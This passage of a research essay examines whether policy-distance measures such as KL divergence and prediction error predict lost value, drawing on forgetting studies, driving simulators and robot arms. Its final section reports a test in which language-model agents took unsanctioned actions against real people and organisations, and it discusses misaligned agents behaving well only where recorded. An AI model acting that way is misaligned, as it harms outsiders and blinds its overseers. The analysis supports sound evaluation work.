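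### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The strongest evidence that policy distance is a good guide to lost value comes from research on *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model that learns a new task gets worse at things it could already do. We can treat this as a value loss by taking the original model as the reference policy and performance on the old tasks as the principal's reward.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, using dozens of settings for each. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with hardly any loss of old ones, while fine-tuning often reached the same level but considerably weakened the old ones.

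The KL divergence from the original model predicted the amount of forgetting, even though the researchers measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in the KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. This is useful in practice because a large model has too many old tasks for anyone to check them all.

To test the relation between KL and forgetting more thoroughly, they built a toy version. A small network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained further on the digits alone. In the digit task, the network answered with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. KL with the original policy as its first argument accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. KL with the arguments reversed accounted for 93%, total variation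 for 80%, and measures of change in the network's weights for between 34% and 58%.

They also changed the distance on purpose. In the toy task, they calculated which correct labels would keep the network as close as possible to its original policy, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same result as reinforcement learning itself. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the training method stayed the same and only the target behaviour changed.

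The toy task also shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original network. Suppose that network is given a handwritten 4 and outputs an even digit half the time, including "8" with probability 0.02. Reinforcement learning rewards every even digit equally, so in the ideal case it doubles all their probabilities, which gives a KL (agent first) of ln 2, or 0.69. A set of example answers might instead label the image "8", which is also correct, but a network that always gave this answer would have a KL of ln 50, or 3.9. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully successful policy.

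Both networks are perfect at the new task, so the extra distance between them doesn't reduce performance there, but it does predict losses on other tasks. Agent B's unusual choices were harmless because they didn't change the critical decision. A neural network, however, uses many of the same parameters for all its tasks, so a large, harmless change on one task can bring a harmful change on another. A principal who finds a large distance on a task where the differences don't matter may still have reason to test the agent on other tasks.

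*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports parts of this. It fine-tuned safety-trained models of several sizes on mathematics problems. Their safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the per-token KL from the starting model grew.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning in two families of language models, on old tasks that included safety tests. But when they removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except in Llama models that they trained to follow instructions. They think reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own current answers. The two papers are compatible, since Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use an explicit penalty in their runs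 either. The penalty may have made little difference because reinforcement learning was already causing so little forgetting.

### Why the prediction can fail on other tasks

A more recent test was less favourable. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. A KL penalty measured on the current task did not prevent it and made the model learn less. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated forgetting because some used very narrow tasks and others used datasets much older than the models, which the models might have seen in their original training.

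They also prove a bound on forgetting that uses the KL divergence on the *old* task:

loss on the old task ≤ B · √(H · K / 2),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and K is the average KL per token with the old policy first, measured on text that the old policy writes. This is Pinsker's inequality again, and it is just as loose as before. With a reward range of 1 and answers of 500 tokens, K would have to stay below 0.00004 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. No such bound is possible with the KL on the new task, because a model could keep its behaviour there exactly the same and change its answers to old prompts completely.

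Developers often no longer have the old data, so Luo and colleagues instead restrain the parameters that changed most while the model was learning its earlier tasks. This reduced forgetting in their experiments. The result is somewhat surprising, because changes in the weights predicted forgetting poorly in the toy task of Shenfeld and colleagues. But restraining selected parameters can help even if the total change is a bad predictor.

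These results are consistent with each other if the forgetting caused by each unit of KL on the new task depends on the tasks and the network. When training runs start from the same model and learn the same new task, they all update the shared parameters in response to similar prompts. A run that changes the model's behaviour more on the new task will then usually change it more on the old ones too, so forgetting per unit of KL is fairly stable and KL predicts forgetting well. With a different pair of tasks or a different network, the same KL can cause much more forgetting or much less.

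A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They represent a policy as a distribution along a line, with old knowledge in one place and the new task in another, and train it until it covers 90% of the new task. If the policy is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old place to reach the new one, and it loses 64% of its overlap with the old knowledge under an objective that corresponds to fine-tuning. If the policy is a mixture of two bell curves, one can stay in the old place, and the mixture loses only 12% under the same objective. Under an objective that corresponds to reinforcement learning, the single curve loses 70% and the mixture loses almost nothing.

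It also matters whether the training selects for the harm. Forgetting is a side effect that training doesn't reward, so the damage tends to grow with the overall amount of change. When an agent optimises a flawed proxy, however, training favours the errors in the proxy that earn the most reward, and the size of the change depends on how efficiently the method finds them. This may be why reinforcement learning and fine-tuning fell on a single curve in the toy study of forgetting, while reinforcement learning and best-of-n fell on separate curves in the study by Gao and colleagues. Distance would be an even worse guide to the damage from a misaligned agent that concentrated its changes on a few critical decisions, since it could do a great deal of damage at a distance that had been harmless in every earlier training run.

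## Observations from driving, robotics and deployed agents

Developers of self-driving cars and robots have long relied on a policy distance because many of their systems learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and comparing a system's actions with a recording is much cheaper and safer than letting it act. Engineers call this comparison an *open-loop* test. In a *closed-loop* test, the system acts and its actions affect what happens next. Researchers have scored many of the same systems both ways, so we can check how well agreement with the recordings predicts closed-loop results.

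These studies usually measure distance as prediction error, the average gap between the system's action and the recorded one across the recorded states. This is only one kind of policy distance. It compares single actions rather than action probabilities, and it counts a different but equally good action as a mistake.

### Two models with the same error

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to predict an automated expert's steering angle from camera images in a simulated town. They then let the models steer through a second town, in weather absent from the training data, while the expert's rules controlled the speed.

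The correlation between a model's mean squared steering error and its rate of completed trips was only 0.39 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect relation. This probably understates the relation somewhat, because the researchers left out the half of the models with the largest errors, and a narrower range of errors usually weakens a correlation. Even so, two models with the same error of 0.0066 in the new town completed 4% and 56% of their trips. In another pair with similar errors, one model drove well and the other crashed on every trip. The one that crashed typically turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and averaging diluted these errors, as it did Agent A's.

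Codevilla and colleagues improved the prediction in two ways. First, they also measured the error on images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right, which raised the correlation to 0.77. These images resemble what a car would see after drifting off course, so they cover some of the states that a model's own mistakes lead to. Second, they replaced squared error with other measures. Absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes, had a correlation of 0.61. A cruder measure, which checked only whether the model steered left, right or straight ahead when the expert did, had a correlation of 0.65.

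### Better prediction with worse driving

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the systems that predicted human driving best tended to drive worst. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The prediction score compares the path a system plans for the next eight seconds with the one the human driver took, and the driving score depends on collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road.

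| System | Prediction | Driving, traffic reacts | Driving, traffic replays recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 92 | 93 |

Without the hybrid, the rank correlation between prediction and driving in reactive traffic is about −0.77. The best predictor, PDM-Open, is a small neural network that receives the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, but nothing about other vehicles. IDM is a formula more than twenty years old that keeps the car in a lane and at a distance from the car ahead. In one example, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its prediction score but did no harm. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane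 correctly, but when it had to drive, its small errors built up until the car left the road.

The hybrid shows why the prediction score can be such a poor guide to the driving score. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so Dauner and colleagues had a neural network adjust the rest of the plan from their best rule-based driver. The prediction score doubled from 42 to 84, while the car drove exactly as before. The last six seconds of the plan were like Agent B's routine decisions, where a different choice loses no value. When the network adjusted the first two seconds as well, the prediction score rose slightly to 87 and the driving score fell from 92 to 58. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed only which part of the plan the network could adjust.

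The comparison between rules and learning is less certain. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, points out that the reactive traffic follows a formula similar to IDM, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. IDM also scored higher than every learned system when the other cars replayed recordings, but its lead over the best one was small (76 to 73).

### What predicts driving better

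More recent driving systems show the same weak relation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for seven systems to compare the average distance between each system's planned path and the recorded one with the system's driving score in the CARLA simulator. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and driving score, but the figures in its table give −0.14. With seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from chance. Two of the systems had nearly equal distances, 0.91 and 0.92, but driving scores of 39 and 66.

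A score from the NAVSIM benchmark did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. NAVSIM simulates the planned path for four seconds among recorded traffic, then checks whether the car would hit anything, leave the road or come too close to other vehicles, and whether it would make progress and drive comfortably. The score therefore estimates a plan's consequences instead of its distance from the human's plan, which makes it closer to a rough measure of value than to a policy distance.

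Even so, the ranking had errors. The system with the best collision and road-keeping scores came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since the closed-loop test penalises slow driving and NAVSIM does not. Progress alone correlated at 0.83 with the driving score and collision avoidance at only 0.45, partly because all eight systems avoided collisions almost equally well. The sample is small, the results come from different papers, and the same system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends also testing systems in reactive traffic and treats scores like NAVSIM's as indirect evidence.

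Very large prediction errors do tell a developer something. The system with the largest error among the seven was also the worst driver, and *DriveE2E* (2025) reports the same for the worst predictor among five systems. Smaller differences are less reliable. Two systems, UniAD and VAD, appear in both comparisons. VAD had the lower error in *DriveE2E* and UniAD had the lower error in the other comparison, but each time the one with the lower error drove worse. (In the second case the driving scores were less than 2 points apart, which could be chance.)

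Prediction error may work best for comparing versions of a single design. Wang and colleagues cite a result from a team at Waymo, the self-driving car company. As the team gave one family of models more data and computing power, prediction error and driving failures followed a regular mathematical relation, but that relation did not hold across different designs. The research on forgetting found a similar pattern with KL divergence.

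### An arm that never moves

Robot developers also have to choose among *checkpoints*, the versions of a policy saved during training. In most machine learning, developers choose the checkpoint with the lowest error on data they held back from training. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, tested this rule by running every checkpoint 50 times in simulation. The rule chose policies whose success rates were 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint's, and choosing the last checkpoint did about as badly. The true gaps are probably a little smaller, because the best result among many checkpoints, each run only 50 times, is usually partly luck.

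In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared policies' errors on validation data with their success rates on a real robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations and ran the 82 resulting policies a total of 930 times. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with larger errors tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of +0.90. The kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

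In 96% of that policy's attempts, the arm never left its resting position. The recordings can't contain this failure, because the human operator always moved eventually. Each recording also begins with a short pause in which staying still is the correct action, so a policy that never starts matches the operator in the state where it gets stuck. That state takes up a small part of each recording but all of a failed attempt, so the error measured on the recordings gives it far too little weight.

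When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, the success rate rose from 5% to 49%, although the error on held-out recordings looked slightly worse. The two errors aren't strictly comparable, because the cut also changed which frames the error covered. The room was darker during the tests than during the recordings, and this policy started more often in brighter light, so unfamiliar conditions caused part of the failure.

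Prediction error tracked success much more closely in attempts where the arm moved. Two other kinds of policy, SmolVLA and π0.5, had nearly equal errors of 4.98 and 5.11 but succeeded in 38% and 73% of all attempts. Counting only attempts in which the arm moved, their success rates were 71% and 73%. Within SmolVLA, the rank correlation between error and success in those attempts was −0.81, so lower error was strongly associated with higher success.

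These results come from one task on one robot arm. Cowling measured the errors of different kinds of policy over different lengths of time, so most comparisons between them are unfair. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both errors cover the next 50 steps.

### Counting only the errors that matter

If harmless errors dominate the average, leaving them out should help. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robots. When a robot moves a bottle, for example, it has to place its gripper precisely, but it can then carry the bottle along many different paths. The carrying takes longer and varies more between demonstrations, so it contributes most of the error.

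The researchers had an AI model watch each recording and mark the intervals that called for precision, such as grasping or inserting an object. They measured the error only in those intervals, after adjusting for small differences in timing and for the way the robot smooths its actions. Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between this error and success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for the ordinary error. The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below the best policy's, while selecting by the new measure gave the best policy.

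Most of the improvement came from selecting the intervals, which alone moved the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78. Shifting the intervals by more than about 40% of their length made the measure worse, which suggests that their position matters. This fits the performance difference lemma. Selecting the intervals took only a rough judgement of where the stakes were high.

The evidence from real robots is weaker. Each comparison covered only four policies, which would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. The measure usually did better than the ordinary error, but for unplugging a device in unfamiliar surroundings, both ranked the policies partly backwards. For that task, one group of people recorded the training data and another recorded the test demonstrations, so a policy could get a high error for having learned the first group's style. Huang, Zheng and colleagues also warn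 that their measure can misjudge a policy that succeeds in a way no demonstration shows.

### What the rankings leave open

A correlation across systems shows how well a distance ranks them but not why, because the distance and the systems' performance can both depend on something else, such as the amount of training data. In Cowling's study, the error on held-back recordings predicted success within each kind of policy no better than the number of training demonstrations did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, it didn't predict success at all. A developer who knew how much data each policy had seen would therefore have learned nothing more about its success from the error.

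These systems also fail because they imitate badly or meet unfamiliar states. None of them pursues a goal that conflicts with its developer's, so we can't infer from the correlations how well prediction error would rank misaligned agents. A misaligned agent could have a low error because it deliberately behaved well in the recorded situations, which no car or robot arm in these studies did.

### Unsanctioned actions in a cybersecurity test

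In a recent test of language-model agents, a few actions accounted for the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, all in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most runs went as intended, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and in some runs faulty instructions had made the task appear impossible within the rules. An average over all 122 runs could make such behaviour look negligible. If each run had 1,000 steps and each unsanctioned action took one, they would make up 0.016%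 of the steps. But most of the 19 were part of one sustained line of activity, which presumably took many steps, so a distance measured on that run alone might have been large. The case is only an illustration of the problem, because AISI's account includes no measurement of policy distance.
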